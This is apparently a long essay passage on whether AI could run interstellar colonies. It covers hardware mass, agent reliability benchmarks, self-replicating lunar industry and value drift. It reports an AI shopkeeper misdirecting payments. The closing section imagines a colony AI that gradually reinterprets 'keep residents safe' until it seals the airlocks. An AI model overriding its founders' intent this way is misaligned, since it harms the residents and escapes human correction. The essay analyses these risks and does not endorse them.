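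Hein and Baxter say that testing an AI's abilities before an interstellar mission is mandatory, and they propose a test for each task on their list. The AI could practise mining on asteroids and construction on the Moon or Mars. Child-rearing is not on the list, so they propose no test for it. A full test is hard to devise, because raising children on Earth with no human adults would put them in a machine's care before anyone knew it was safe. Engineers could try out parts of the job, such as teaching or night-time care, with parents present, but the first complete attempt would take place on the seedship, light years from help.

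### How much the computer would weigh

A starship's designers have to know the weight of the computer needed to run an AI that can do all this. Hein and Baxter forecast this weight for the years 2050 to 2060, building on an estimate that Hein published in 2016. They assume that a human-level AI would need as much computing power as a human brain, which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had earlier put at about 10^20 operations a second.

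The estimate is based on a supercomputer called MareNostrum, which performed 2.5 × 10^10 operations a second per kilogram. It assumes a 100,000-fold improvement by 2050, to 2.5 × 10^15. At that rate, 10^20 operations a second would require 40 tonnes of computing equipment.

Power was much harder to predict, and estimates for existing or near-future hardware range from 1 megawatt to 100 gigawatts. The mass estimate corresponds to 100 megawatts. At one kilowatt per kilogram, solar cells for that much power weigh 100 tonnes. The computer turns the power into heat, which a spacecraft must radiate away unless it throws mass overboard. Radiators that handle one kilowatt per kilogram add another 100 tonnes. With 40 tonnes of computing equipment and half that for other systems, the total is 260 tonnes. This covers only the part of the ship that reaches the star.

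Today's hardware provides a check on the forecast. Leading AI developers now use Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, each with 72 graphics processors, and Tom's Hardware has seen some running models for OpenAI. NVIDIA, the manufacturer, lists a rack's speed at several levels of numerical precision. TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Vera Rubin Promises 10x Efficiency as AI Power Demands Surge* gives the weight as close to two tons, or about 1.8 tonnes. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes cooling equipment for 227 kilowatts per rack. The table shows what it would take to reach 10^20 operations a second.

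| Precision | Operations a second per rack | Racks needed | Mass | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 3.6 × 10^18 | 28 | 50 tonnes | 6 megawatts |
| 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^17 | about 350 | 620 tonnes | 79 megawatts |
| 64-bit | 2.4 × 10^15 | about 42,000 | 75,000 tonnes | 9,500 megawatts |

At 4-bit precision, the computing equipment is already almost as light as Hein and Baxter expected for 2050, and it needs about a sixteenth of the power. By their ratios, the solar cells and radiators would weigh about 6 tonnes each and the other systems 25 tonnes. The total would be just under 90 tonnes instead of 260.

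That comparison makes the new racks look faster than they are. The 4-bit speed is a "sparse" figure, which counts calculations that the chip can skip because they involve zeros. Engineers also usually rate supercomputers such as MareNostrum at 64 bits, and at that precision the forecast is still very far from being met. Low precision is still the fairer standard here, because developers run large language models at low precision.

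The target of 10^20 may be too high. NVIDIA charts how fast its racks run trained models with up to two trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At four bits each, these parameters take up one terabyte, about a twentieth of the fast memory in a single rack, so one rack can hold and run a very large model. For comparison, Hein put the mass needed to carry one human to another star at about 100 tonnes.

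None of these racks could fly as they are, since data centres cool them with pumped liquid and cooling towers. NVIDIA has announced a version for space, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration*, but it is meant for data centres in Earth orbit. On an interstellar flight, cosmic rays could destroy circuits over many years. Hein and Baxter would switch the main AI off between the stars, where it has no source of power. But they expect the AI to handle maintenance and faults during the voyage, so the ship would need a second, smaller system that stays on.

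After arrival, the computer would need constant repair. Hein and Baxter suggest a store of spare parts and robots to install them. When the spares ran out, the colony would have to make new ones. Even excluding its main chips, a Vera Rubin rack uses parts from more than 80 suppliers in at least 20 countries.

### Working alone for long periods

A colony's AI would also have to keep working sensibly for decades (thirty years is about 11,000 days). By comparison, AI agents in late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

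Running a small business is a closer comparison, because the work never ends and mistakes carry over from one week to the next. In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, while people stocked the shelves. It lost money. Customers talked it into discounts, it sold some goods for less than they had cost, and it once told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Newer models did better later that year, partly because the team made them check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. These models are old now, but this kind of mistake is still relevant. Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do each of the tasks but did not do them properly every time.

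Researchers have found the same weakness in other long tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of agents and reports that leading models often fail to complete tasks with many steps. The chance of success drops sharply as tasks get longer. The paper also cites Rabanser and colleagues (2026), who found that agents' consistency had improved more slowly than their accuracy.

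### Being right every time

Kelly and colleagues at Google designed a test to separate what a model can do at its best from what it does reliably. The questions are easy for people. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front that have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and the questions within a group differ only in details such as names or layout.

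Each model answered every question six times. The researchers calculated the chance that four answers picked at random from the six would all be correct, and multiplied the results for the four questions in a group. A model that gets three questions right every time and the fourth five times out of six has answered 23 of 24 correctly, or 96 per cent. Its consistency score for that group is only one third, because two thirds of the possible sets of four answers to the fourth question include the wrong one.

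The five best of the 18 models gave the right answer 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right every time. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 percentage points behind it on single tries but 29 points behind on consistency.

Most of the work of keeping people alive in a colony is easy but endlessly repeated, so the AI would have to do it reliably. For some other tasks, only its best attempt matters. To design a new pump, for example, the AI can produce a hundred designs, test them in simulation and build the best, so the other 99 do no harm. But it can't undo a mistake with an airlock by trying again. Ten infants fed six times a day need 21,900 feeds a year. An AI that got 99.9 per cent of them right would still make about 22 mistakes, some of which could be serious.

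These percentages don't predict how often a colony's AI would fail. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had already defeated at least one model, so their test is harder for AI than ordinary work, and the models had no tools. Human volunteers, who also worked without calculators or other aids, were given one question per group and got about 91 per cent right. Their mistakes were mostly ordinary carelessness, which engineers have long experience of designing around.

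### What redundancy can repair

The usual remedy for unreliable parts is to have several of them. Suppose an AI misreads one gauge in 50. If three copies read the gauge separately and the majority decides, the colony acts on a false reading only if at least two copies are wrong. If their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong about once in 845 readings. A single rack can hold a large model, so a colony could have room for the extra copies.

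The errors are only partly independent. Kelly and colleagues found that, on average, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. On such questions, copies of the same model would agree on the wrong answer. If half of the misread gauges were of this kind, the vote of three would still be wrong about once in 100 readings, half as often as one AI alone.

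Using models from different companies helps, but less than one might hope, because they often fail on the same question. In one group of four question variants about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 wrong answers, and the other three together accounted for 11.

When one of the 12 best models had trouble with a group of four questions, usually only one question caused the errors, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. A small change in the picture or the wording was often enough to change whether the model answered correctly. A colony could therefore get better redundancy from presenting the same situation in different ways than from asking more AIs to look at the same picture. For example, it could photograph a valve from two sides and also measure the pressure in the pipe. About 73 per cent of the wrong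 answers were errors of visual perception, often about the positions or number of objects, so a sensor that doesn't rely on pictures would be particularly valuable.

More thinking time helps AI much less with visual tasks than with mathematical ones. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. More computing power would therefore probably improve a colony AI's engineering more than its ability to interpret images.

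People could fill some of this gap. The volunteers did best on visual questions and worst on logic and arithmetic, while the models did the reverse. In a settlement, a resident could go and look at the valve, but on a seedship the AI would have only children to ask for most of the first two decades.

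## Building an industry without workers or supplies from Earth

However well an AI runs a colony, its pumps will wear out and radiation will degrade its solar cells. The colony has to make replacements or import them. A colony's closure is the share of its parts and materials that it can make itself, which engineers usually measure by mass.

Suppose a colony adds 1,000 tonnes of equipment a year at 95 per cent closure, making 950 tonnes itself and importing 50. If its output doubles every two years and its closure stays the same, after 20 years it will add about a million tonnes a year and import more than 51,000 tonnes, which would take over 500 landings of 100 tonnes each. To hold its imports at 50 tonnes a year, the colony would have to raise its closure to 99.995 per cent.

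The mass of the missing parts is also a poor guide to how much depends on them. A robot may be 99 per cent locally made by mass and still be useless without a control chip that weighs a few grams. Freitas and Gilbreath call such imports "vitamin parts" and give microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples. Earlier studies had concluded that some space factories could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure, though these factories did not have to copy themselves.

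Besides matter closure, Freitas and Gilbreath describe energy closure, which means generating enough power in the right form, and information closure, which means commanding and controlling every process without outside help. A factory that workers on Earth steer by radio lacks information closure, even if it makes all its own parts. In an AI-run colony, the AI would have to provide that control.

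### Why the last few per cent are so hard

Some elements are scarce where the colony stands. Freitas and Gilbreath measure this with an extraction ratio R, the kilograms of lunar soil that a factory must process for each kilogram of machinery:

R = O / (E × I)

For each element, the soil needed per kilogram of machine is R = O/(I × E) kilograms. O is the element's share of the machine, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, assumed to be 93 per cent. Suppose a machine is half iron and 1 per cent copper. Iron makes up 13.2 per cent of the soil on the Moon's dark plains, so its R is about 4. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so its R is about 750. The plant can extract all the elements from the same soil, so the element with the highest R determines how much it must dig. Each kilogram of this machine would require about 750 kilograms of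 soil to supply its ten grams of copper.

Designers could use aluminium wire instead of copper. Aluminium conducts less well, but it makes up 6.8 per cent of the soil. Avoiding scarce elements would also reduce the digging needed for a whole factory. A factory built from the 84 elements that American industry uses would need an extraction ratio of 2,984 for complete closure, while a design restricted to 18 elements would need only 45. Either design could exceed 90 per cent closure at a ratio of 14 or less, so most of the digging for complete closure would go towards the last 10 per cent.

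Choosing manufacturing methods carefully also helps. Freitas and Merkle describe a lunar factory by the engineer Gregory Chirikjian that would cast its parts in moulds. Castings can be used to make new moulds, whereas a factory that formed parts with lasers would also have to make lasers. Alex Ellery, who works on self-replicating machines at Carleton University in Canada, keeps the lists of materials and parts short. Even so, Ellery expects to import table salt as a chemical reagent. Chlorine, one of the salt's two elements, makes up only about 26 parts per million of lunar soil.

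Complicated parts are a separate problem, because each one may need a new machine with parts of its own. If each part on the colony's list of parts to make adds half a new part on average, the list doubles and then stops growing. If each adds nine tenths of a new part, the list grows tenfold, and if each adds one or more, the list never ends. Earth's economy makes all the machines that make its machines, so the list can end. Freitas and Gilbreath could not say how small such an economy could be.

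Computer chips would be the hardest product to make. Silicon makes up a fifth of the lunar soil, but making chips requires very pure silicon and extremely precise machines. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) models the growth of a lunar industry and points out that chip-making equipment is expensive to launch and that copying it would take up much of the industry's capacity. It predicts that the first lunar chips will have less densely packed transistors than chips from Earth.

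That might be good enough for a pump, but the AI may need the best chips available. If the AI used one 1.8-tonne Vera Rubin rack and replaced it every five years, 20 racks would last a century and weigh 36 tonnes. A colony that stayed the same size could bring that many with it, provided the stored chips did not deteriorate. But a growing colony needs electronics in every new machine. In Metzger and colleagues' first design, each humanoid robot contains 15 kilograms of electronics, so 100,000 of them would contain 1,500 tonnes.

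### NASA's 100-tonne factory

NASA's 1980 summer study proposed landing a complete factory, or "seed", on the Moon that could copy itself from the start. In the design described by Freitas and Zachary (1981), robots would level a site and melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to make paving slabs. On the slabs they would build a round factory 120 metres across, under a roof of solar cells. One section extracts elements from the soil, another turns them into parts, and a third assembles the parts into machines. Unpacking would take a year. After that, the factory would make 100 tonnes of its own components each year, enough for one copy.

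If every factory builds one copy a year, there will be 512 factories after ten years, together making 51,200 tonnes a year. Freitas and Zachary also calculate that if all the factories work together on each new copy, output will reach about a million tonnes a year in the same time, roughly 20 times as much. The whole difference comes from assuming that thousands of factories can work on one copy without interfering with each other.

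Freitas and Zachary estimate that a full description of the seed would take up 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a phone today. Storing the plans is therefore easier than making decisions they don't cover. Freitas and Zachary left open whether workers on Earth would operate the factory directly, its computer would do the routine work under human supervision, or people would live there and help. They call their numbers crude estimates and the design a proof of principle.

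### Starting with eight tonnes

Metzger and colleagues, who worked at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, propose starting with much less and letting the industry grow until it can sustain itself. Their paper first appeared in the *Journal of Aerospace Engineering* in April 2012 (the 2016 version is a later posting), so its forecasts about robots are more than 14 years old.

The first set of machines weighs about 7.7 tonnes. It has a power station, five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots that assemble and repair everything. Together, the machines make 4 kilograms of parts an hour. Near the lunar poles, where the Sun might power them 70 per cent of the time, they would make about 24.5 tonnes a year.

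This set is too small to copy itself. It makes cruder machines from poor alloys, and these machines need 2.5 times the mass to do the same work. Metzger and colleagues compare them to machines from the 1700s. Each generation builds a more advanced one, using designs from Earth, until the industry reaches today's level of technology.

| Generation | What it adds | Electronics | Who controls the robots |
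|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Arrive inside finished machines | Operators on Earth or at a lunar outpost |
| 2 and 2.5 | Larger output, then plastics and rubbers | Imported boxes, plus a few simple local components | Operators on Earth |
| 3 | More chemicals, simple fabrics, construction equipment | 90 per cent local, with imported chips | Operators on Earth, with trials of autonomy |
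| 4 | Large plants, advanced materials, machines for making chips | 95 per cent local | The robots, closely supervised |
| 5 | Electronics and robot factories, local chips | 99 per cent local | The robots, loosely supervised |
| 6 | Everything the industry needs | All local | The robots, almost alone |

Metzger and colleagues run the model at two speeds, both with a new generation every two years. In the fast case, the printers run without pause. The industry receives 41 tonnes of equipment from Earth in total and ends up with as much as 40,000 tonnes of machines and 100,000 humanoid robots. In the slow case, the printers run half as much. The industry receives only 12 tonnes from Earth and ends up with 156 tonnes of machines and 60 robots, which puts it about eight years behind the fast case.

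The slow case needs less cargo because it builds few machines while their electronics still come from Earth. The industry stays at around 100 tonnes until it can make everything itself, and only then grows quickly. Metzger and colleagues note that NASA's 1980 seed had the same mass. That seed would be launched entirely from Earth, whereas their industry reaches 100 tonnes mostly with lunar material. In a version of the model where the Moon never makes its own chips, imports from Earth grow exponentially with the industry.

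Metzger and colleagues estimated that, at the launch prices of the time, getting the equipment for the slow case into Earth orbit would cost about $0.5 billion, compared with $4 billion for a 100-tonne seed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 480*, estimates that SpaceX's Starship rocket could land the 12 to 41 tonnes on the Moon for $1.5 billion to $4.2 billion. These figures cover only transport. They exclude the costs of developing the machines and paying people to operate them, which Metzger and colleagues did not estimate.

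### What the growth rate assumes

The model's results depend most on how fast the machines can make parts relative to the machines' own weight. Metzger and colleagues assume that each printer makes 0.5 kilograms an hour, while commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15. At those lower speeds, a generation could take ten years instead of two, and the whole process could take 60 years or more. They suggest printing moulds and casting most of the parts, which they think could reach a kilogram an hour.

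Sunlight matters almost as much. If the machines had power 40 per cent of the time instead of 70, the industry would end up less than a tenth of the size. If the robots took three times as long to assemble things, Earth would have to land about 83 tonnes, mostly because more robots would be needed early on. The planners could avoid the extra mass by letting the process take another six to eight years.

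The figures for local electronics are targets that Metzger and colleagues put into the model, so the model can't show that the industry would meet them. The most doubtful target is making chips locally in the fifth generation, which requires lithography machines to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Metzger and colleagues expect that after a couple more decades of progress, robots will build these machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. If robots can't build them, growth must slow or imports must continue.

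They also project the growth far beyond the Moon. Their fifth-generation industry uses 10^15 joules a year, about a hundred-thousandth of what the United States uses. If that figure tripled every year, it would pass US energy use in 11 years. At 20 per cent growth a year, which would still be extraordinary for an industry on Earth, it would take 63 years.

The lunar plan also relies on a forecast of AI progress by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to reach the level of a lizard by 2020, a mouse by 2030, a monkey by 2040 and a human by 2050. A lizard-level robot recognises objects by their use, and a mouse-level one learns from success and failure. Only human-level robots reason abstractly and make decisions when something unexpected happens. The plan requires only mouse-level robots by its end.

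AI has developed in a different order. It can now prove difficult theorems, but giving robots skilled hands is still a research problem. Clark describes a glove that Meta's researchers built to record how people handle objects, because the fingers are often hidden from cameras. A lunar industry might therefore have an AI that can redesign a refinery before it has robots that can reliably replace the refinery's seals. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), Metzger's follow-up to the model, describes a human outpost nearby as "highly desirable" while the industry is getting started.

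### From remote operators to local judgement

The lunar plan can begin with simple robots because people on Earth will do most of the thinking. An operator would control a virtual copy of a robot in a virtual copy of its surroundings, and the real robot would imitate the virtual one's movements as closely as it could. Metzger and colleagues think this method could cope with the short signal delay between Earth and the Moon, even for screwing parts together.

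If a robot fitting a pump needs 50 corrections from an operator on Earth, and each has to wait for a new picture, the signals add about two minutes to the job on the Moon. They add almost 37 hours on Mars at its farthest and 435 years at Alpha Centauri. Robots on Mars must therefore find a dropped bolt or deal with a jammed thread on their own. People on Earth could still send the pump's design, approve the week's production plan, and work out why a batch of castings had cracked. If that answer took a day, the colony would lose a day's output of castings.

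Even on the Moon, remote operation becomes impractical as the industry grows. Running one robot around the clock takes about four operators working 40-hour weeks. About 250 people could run the 60 robots in the slow case, but the fast case has 100,000 robots and would need 420,000 people. Remote operation also would not work in the asteroid belt. For both reasons, Metzger and colleagues plan to give the robots control gradually, as they prove reliable, with people still able to take over.

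Distance also affects supplies. If a lunar factory runs out of bearings, Earth can send more on the next rocket. Good opportunities to launch to Mars come about every 26 months, so a colony there would need to keep large stocks or make more of its own supplies. Starting an industry in the asteroid belt would be harder still. Metzger and colleagues would send 72 tonnes of equipment and robots there, more than nine times the mass of the first lunar set.

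An industry at another star has to reach complete closure, making everything it needs locally, as Metzger's follow-up says of starships that copy themselves. A ship could carry the 12 tonnes that the slow lunar case imports, but its builders would have to choose every item before launch. With a lunar industry, they could see what had broken and change the next delivery to the Moon.

Metzger and colleagues also expect engineers to spend years adapting Earth's methods to lunar conditions. An AI at Alpha Centauri would have to do that research alone, on ores and at temperatures that nobody had tested. It would need the independence of their sixth generation of lunar industry while still using first-generation machines. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) doubts that today's language models are suited to such work, because they lack the link between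 sensing and movement that a machine needs in an unknown physical world. Ellery prefers AI that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Language models have since planned rover drives on Mars, but people supplied the maps and checked the routes.

### Plans and working machines

SpaceX has announced the most ambitious plans for lunar industry. On 4 August 2026, Elon Musk told investors that the company would build factories on the Moon with the help of robots. The factories would make Starmind satellites, which are meant to run AI in space (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*). Musk spoke of making solar panels and radiators there and using an electromagnetic launcher to send the satellites into space. He gave no details about the robots.

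Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*, reports that the company's prospectus would have the factories use lunar raw materials but get their chips from Earth, so the company does not aim for full closure. This makes sense for a factory a few days' flight from its supplier, because panels and radiators are heavy and fairly simple, while chips are light and very hard to make.

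Musk said it would happen "faster than you think", but Kovac cautions in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* that Musk's timelines don't always hold up. Kovac also quotes Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science, who finds lunar manufacturing reasonable because satellites need less fuel to leave the Moon than to leave Earth. The fuel saving is a good reason to want a factory on the Moon, but it doesn't show that robots could build one.

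At least the rocket already exists, as Starship reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and released 26 satellites, according to Kennedy (2026) in *Is Starmind Realistic?*. In November, NASA chose SpaceX and seven other companies to compete for up to $10 billion of cargo deliveries to the Moon. Osmonbekov reports that NASA plans to install power, transport and communications for a lunar base between 2029 and 2032, and then make the base habitable for astronauts. This would provide some of what a lunar industry needs, but NASA plans to supply the base from Earth.

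Construction machinery is closer to use than factories are. Interlune, a space resources company, and Vermeer, an industrial equipment maker, showed a full-size prototype of a lunar excavator in May 2025. In July 2026, Interlune announced that the two would expand their partnership to build infrastructure for a Moon base (Interlune, 2026). Their machines are meant to clear ground, firm up soil for landing pads and lay roads without constant human control. The first tests of a tool for preparing sites are due in 2028, according to a Russian-language report, *Автономные роботы построят базы на Луне* ("Autonomous robots will build bases on the Moon"). Such an excavator could do one of the jobs in Metzger and colleagues' first generation, but it would not make parts.

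Freitas and Gilbreath proposed a series of tests for self-replicating hardware that is still a good way to measure progress. First, a robot must build a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy must build another. Next, the robot must also make other useful products. It must then work from metal bars and sheets, and finally from raw minerals.

Engineers have passed versions of the first test. In 2005, a group at Cornell University built a stack of four motorised cubes that assembled another stack in a few minutes from cubes that people supplied. Those cubes already contained motors and electronics, so most of the difficulty had been solved in advance. Von Neumann had warned that self-replication becomes trivial if the starting parts are complex enough. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot.

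RepRap, an open-source 3D printer from the University of Bath, printed a set of its own plastic parts in 2008, but people had to supply the motors, electronics and metal rods and put the printer together. Ellery is trying to print motors and electronics too. In *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value*, Ellery describes this as the basis for a general-purpose factory that could copy itself, and says the technology is still under development. No machine has yet copied itself from raw minerals, even on Earth, where engineers could supply missing parts.

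## Whether the AI's purposes would last

A colony that made all its own parts would also have to copy its AI's software, because memory units wear out. Over 500 years it might replace its machinery dozens of times, and the AI would learn a great deal that the colony's founders never knew. The colony could stop serving the founders' aims at any point, because the AI's stored instructions became corrupted, the machines got worse with each generation, or the AI's goals changed as a result of what it had learned. Researchers use the term value drift for a change over time in the goals of an AI or a line of its copies.

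### Errors in copying

Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that copying errors were so dangerous that no wise civilisation would build self-replicating probes. They were answering Tipler's claim that such probes would by now have filled the galaxy. Wiley (2011) reports in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* that they feared that a mutated probe might wipe out its makers' home world, or that its descendants might ignore every limit on reproduction and turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. Ellery estimates that this process would end with about 10^47 probes after 150 generations.

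Wiley finds one of the best replies to Sagan and Newman in the paper they were attacking, by Tipler. Tipler accepted that probes could mutate but pointed out that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan for it. They could design a probe so that a mutated copy never starts up, and Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough. A checksum is a short number calculated from all the data in a file. After copying the file, the probe calculates the number again from the copy and discards the copy if the result differs. Ordinary computer memory gives some idea of how well engineers can control such errors. Its cells constantly leak charge and the computer has to keep refreshing them, yet errors that escape both detection and correction are very rare.

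A colony could also compare several copies and go by the majority. Suppose one copy in a million comes out wrong and errors in different copies are independent. With three copies, the majority is wrong if any of the three possible pairs fails together, so the chance is about 3 × (10^−6)^2, or 3 in 10^12. With five, at least three must be wrong. There are ten ways to pick those three, so the chance is about 10 × (10^−6)^3, or 1 in 10^17.

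Wiley estimates that exploring the whole galaxy would take about 10^11 replications, roughly one for each star. The table shows how many failures to expect over that many replications. The last column adds a fault that, once in a billion replications, damages every copy in the same way.

| Copies compared | Chance of a wrong result | Expected failures, independent errors | Expected failures with the shared fault |
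|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10^6 | 100,000 | 100,100 |
| 3 | 3 in 10^12 | 0.3 | About 100 |
| 5 | 1 in 10^17 | 0.000001 | 100 |

If errors are independent, five copies would be enough for the whole galaxy. A single colony would need far fewer replications. If it copied its AI every day for a thousand years and compared three copies each time, the chance of any failure would be about one in a million. This estimate is slightly pessimistic, because two damaged copies would usually be damaged in different places, and a bit-by-bit comparison could then repair both.

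In a line of probes, however, each probe passes its errors on. Producing 10^11 probes takes about 37 doublings, so a probe in the last generation comes after about 37 rounds of copying. With three copies compared in each round, about 11 probes in the final fleet would carry an inherited error on average. Most fleets would have none, but in a few, an early failure would leave a large share of the probes with an error.

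Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, relies on the same methods to argue that AI could keep an institution's goals fixed for millions of years. They point out that protecting against random hardware errors stays practical even for enormous computations. The extra hardware needed grows with the logarithm of the number of operations, so a trillion operations need only twice as much as a million.

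This calculation fails when a single fault affects every copy. A meteorite that hits the computer damages all the data in it, however they are encoded. Forethought proposes storing copies far apart. That works against meteorites, but it doesn't help if the program that compares the copies has a bug, since every site runs the same program. The founders could have separate teams write several comparison programs, though people often make similar mistakes. Comparing the copies also won't reveal an instruction that was wrong from the start, because all the copies will match.

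Wiley also compares probes with living cells. The human body goes through about 10^16 cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many as the replications in Wiley's galactic mission, and many people never get cancer. The whole fleet's risk of a "cancer" should therefore be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's, or less if engineers do better than evolution. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, object that a probe is not like a single cell, because it has many cell-like components and complex software. This could easily reverse the result. If each probe had a million components that could go wrong in copying, the mission would involve copying components 10^17 times, ten times the number of cell divisions. Nicholson and Forgan still agree with Wiley that the risk of mutation would not stop every civilisation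 from building probes.

### Machines that get worse

A colony's machines may become too inaccurate to carry out their instructions, even if the instructions themselves stay perfect. Axel Kowald, who works on ageing at Newcastle University, thinks this could stop self-replicating probes even if their software had no errors. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) starts from the way cells make proteins. They use large structures called ribosomes, which are partly protein themselves, so ribosomes make parts for new ribosomes. If they work too inaccurately, each generation is worse than the last until protein production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above a certain threshold of accuracy, the error rate settles at a steady level instead, and living cells normally stay above that threshold.

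Errors in a colony's machine tools could also either level off or keep growing. Suppose a lathe cuts the parts for its successor, passes on half of its own error and adds one micrometre of new error. After several generations, the error settles at two micrometres. If each lathe instead passes on all of its error, the total grows by a micrometre every generation.

Kowald illustrates the bad case with what he calls a toy model. A probe starts in perfect condition, and each generation keeps a fraction q of the previous one's ability to function, so after n generations the condition is

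S(n) = q^n

The time it takes to build the next probe is

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

where S_d is the condition at which building stops altogether and k sets the overall speed. Kowald supposes that each generation loses 5 per cent, that building stops at 10 per cent, and that the first copy takes 500 years. By these formulas, a copy takes about 1,640 years by the 20th generation and nearly 15,000 by the 40th. After 45 generations, the probes can no longer reproduce. If the stars are 5 light years apart, the probes never get farther than 225 light years from home.

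The model can't show that this would happen, because it assumes a loss in every generation. Kowald concedes that engineers could build a probe accurate enough to avoid the catastrophe, but argues that they would choose not to. Higher accuracy means more rejected parts and more machines for checking them, which makes each replication slower. Even without errors, it would take 40,000 years to reach stars 200 light years away, and few people would pay for results that arrive so long after their deaths. The designers would therefore accept a faster probe that wears out after enough generations.

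This argument is weaker for a colony than for a probe. A colony that remade its machine tools every 20 years would go through 45 generations of them in 900 years, and its residents would have good reason to want it to last longer than that. They or the AI could also anticipate the problem, since parts that no longer fit are much easier to notice than a gradual change in aims.

Of Ellery's two replies to Kowald, only the suggestion of precise measurement and calibration addresses the catastrophe Kowald describes. If the colony checks each new lathe against an independent standard of length, errors in the lathe that made it won't carry over. The standard could be the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same at every star, but the colony would still need to build instruments good enough to use it. Ellery also expects error-correcting codes to rule out a cumulative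 catastrophe by protecting the probe's instructions, but Kowald's catastrophe happens even when the instructions are perfect.

Kowald's model also gives every probe in a generation the same condition. In reality, some copies would be better than others and would leave more descendants. Ellery notes that a fleet keeps growing as long as probes replicate faster than they fail. This would help the fleet survive, but it would also subject the probes to natural selection, which favors probes that reproduce more, whether or not they carry out the mission.

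Manufacturing errors and corrupted data can also make each other worse. The earlier calculation holds only if the errors are independent, but if one worn machine makes all five of a colony's memory units, they may all fail in the same way.

Ellery would limit the damage from any mutation by giving each line of probes a maximum number of generations, like the Hayflick limit on how often human cells can divide. That could suit a fleet of explorers, but a colony has to keep replacing its machines for as long as it exists, so the limit would eventually end the colony.

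### When copies turn on each other

Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that if mutated probes began to use other probes as raw material, these predators would slow down the exploration of the galaxy. Wiley doubts this because probes leave each star at top speed in every direction, and a predator that had to stop and replicate could not overtake them all.

An earlier model of predator probes used the standard Lotka-Volterra equations for foxes and rabbits, in which both populations rise and fall in cycles. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, think those equations leave out something important. Foxes starve without rabbits, but a predator probe could still mine asteroids. Their version is

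dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

Here x is the number of original probes and y is the number of predators. The originals multiply at rate α, are consumed by predators at a rate set by β, and mutate into predators at rate B. The predators increase in number by consuming originals (δ) and using ordinary raw material (A), and they break down at rate γ.

The number of originals falls whenever y is greater than (α − B)/β. If A is greater than γ, the predators multiply even with nothing to hunt, so y eventually passes that threshold and stays above it. The originals then die out, and the predators spread through the galaxy about as fast as the originals would have. The same thing happens if B is zero, so a single past mutation would be enough. In Chen and colleagues' model, predator and prey populations oscillate, as Ellery expects, only if the predators can't keep their numbers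 up on raw material alone.

These results depend on a mutant that can hunt, mine and reproduce. The model does not estimate how likely such a mutant is, and its rates are only illustrative. It also leaves out travel between stars, so it does not address Wiley's point about the chase. That point is less reassuring for a colony, which stays in one place, so a recycling robot that began to mistake working pumps for scrap could easily reach them.

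Chen and colleagues advise designers against a "kill" code that stops a probe from gathering material once it can no longer recognise other probes as its own kind. With such a code, a mutation could affect recognition and foraging together and produce a predator that lives only on the original probes. The total number of probes would then stop growing exponentially. But they assume that the makers want as many probes as possible, whatever the probes do. Founders who cared about the mission would lose everything if mutants replaced the originals, however well the mutants multiplied. Tipler's idea of a mutated copy that never starts up is still better for such founders.

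### What learning can change

Wiley proposes testing fears about intelligent probes by comparing the probes to a group of brilliant and wise humans exploring the galaxy. If we can't imagine something happening to the humans, we should not expect it of the probes either. Such a group would be very unlikely to convert the galaxy into copies of itself by accident, but it might well change its mind about the mission, even if its members' brains were undamaged.

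Error correction makes sure that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but Forethought points out that it can't prevent changes that come from running those programs correctly. Suppose the founders tell a colony's AI to keep the residents safe. Over forty years, it learns that most serious injuries happen outside the habitat, so it shortens the residents' walks, then allows them only in emergencies, and finally seals the airlocks. The original instruction is intact and each step followed from good evidence, but the AI now understands "safe" in a way that would have horrified the founders.

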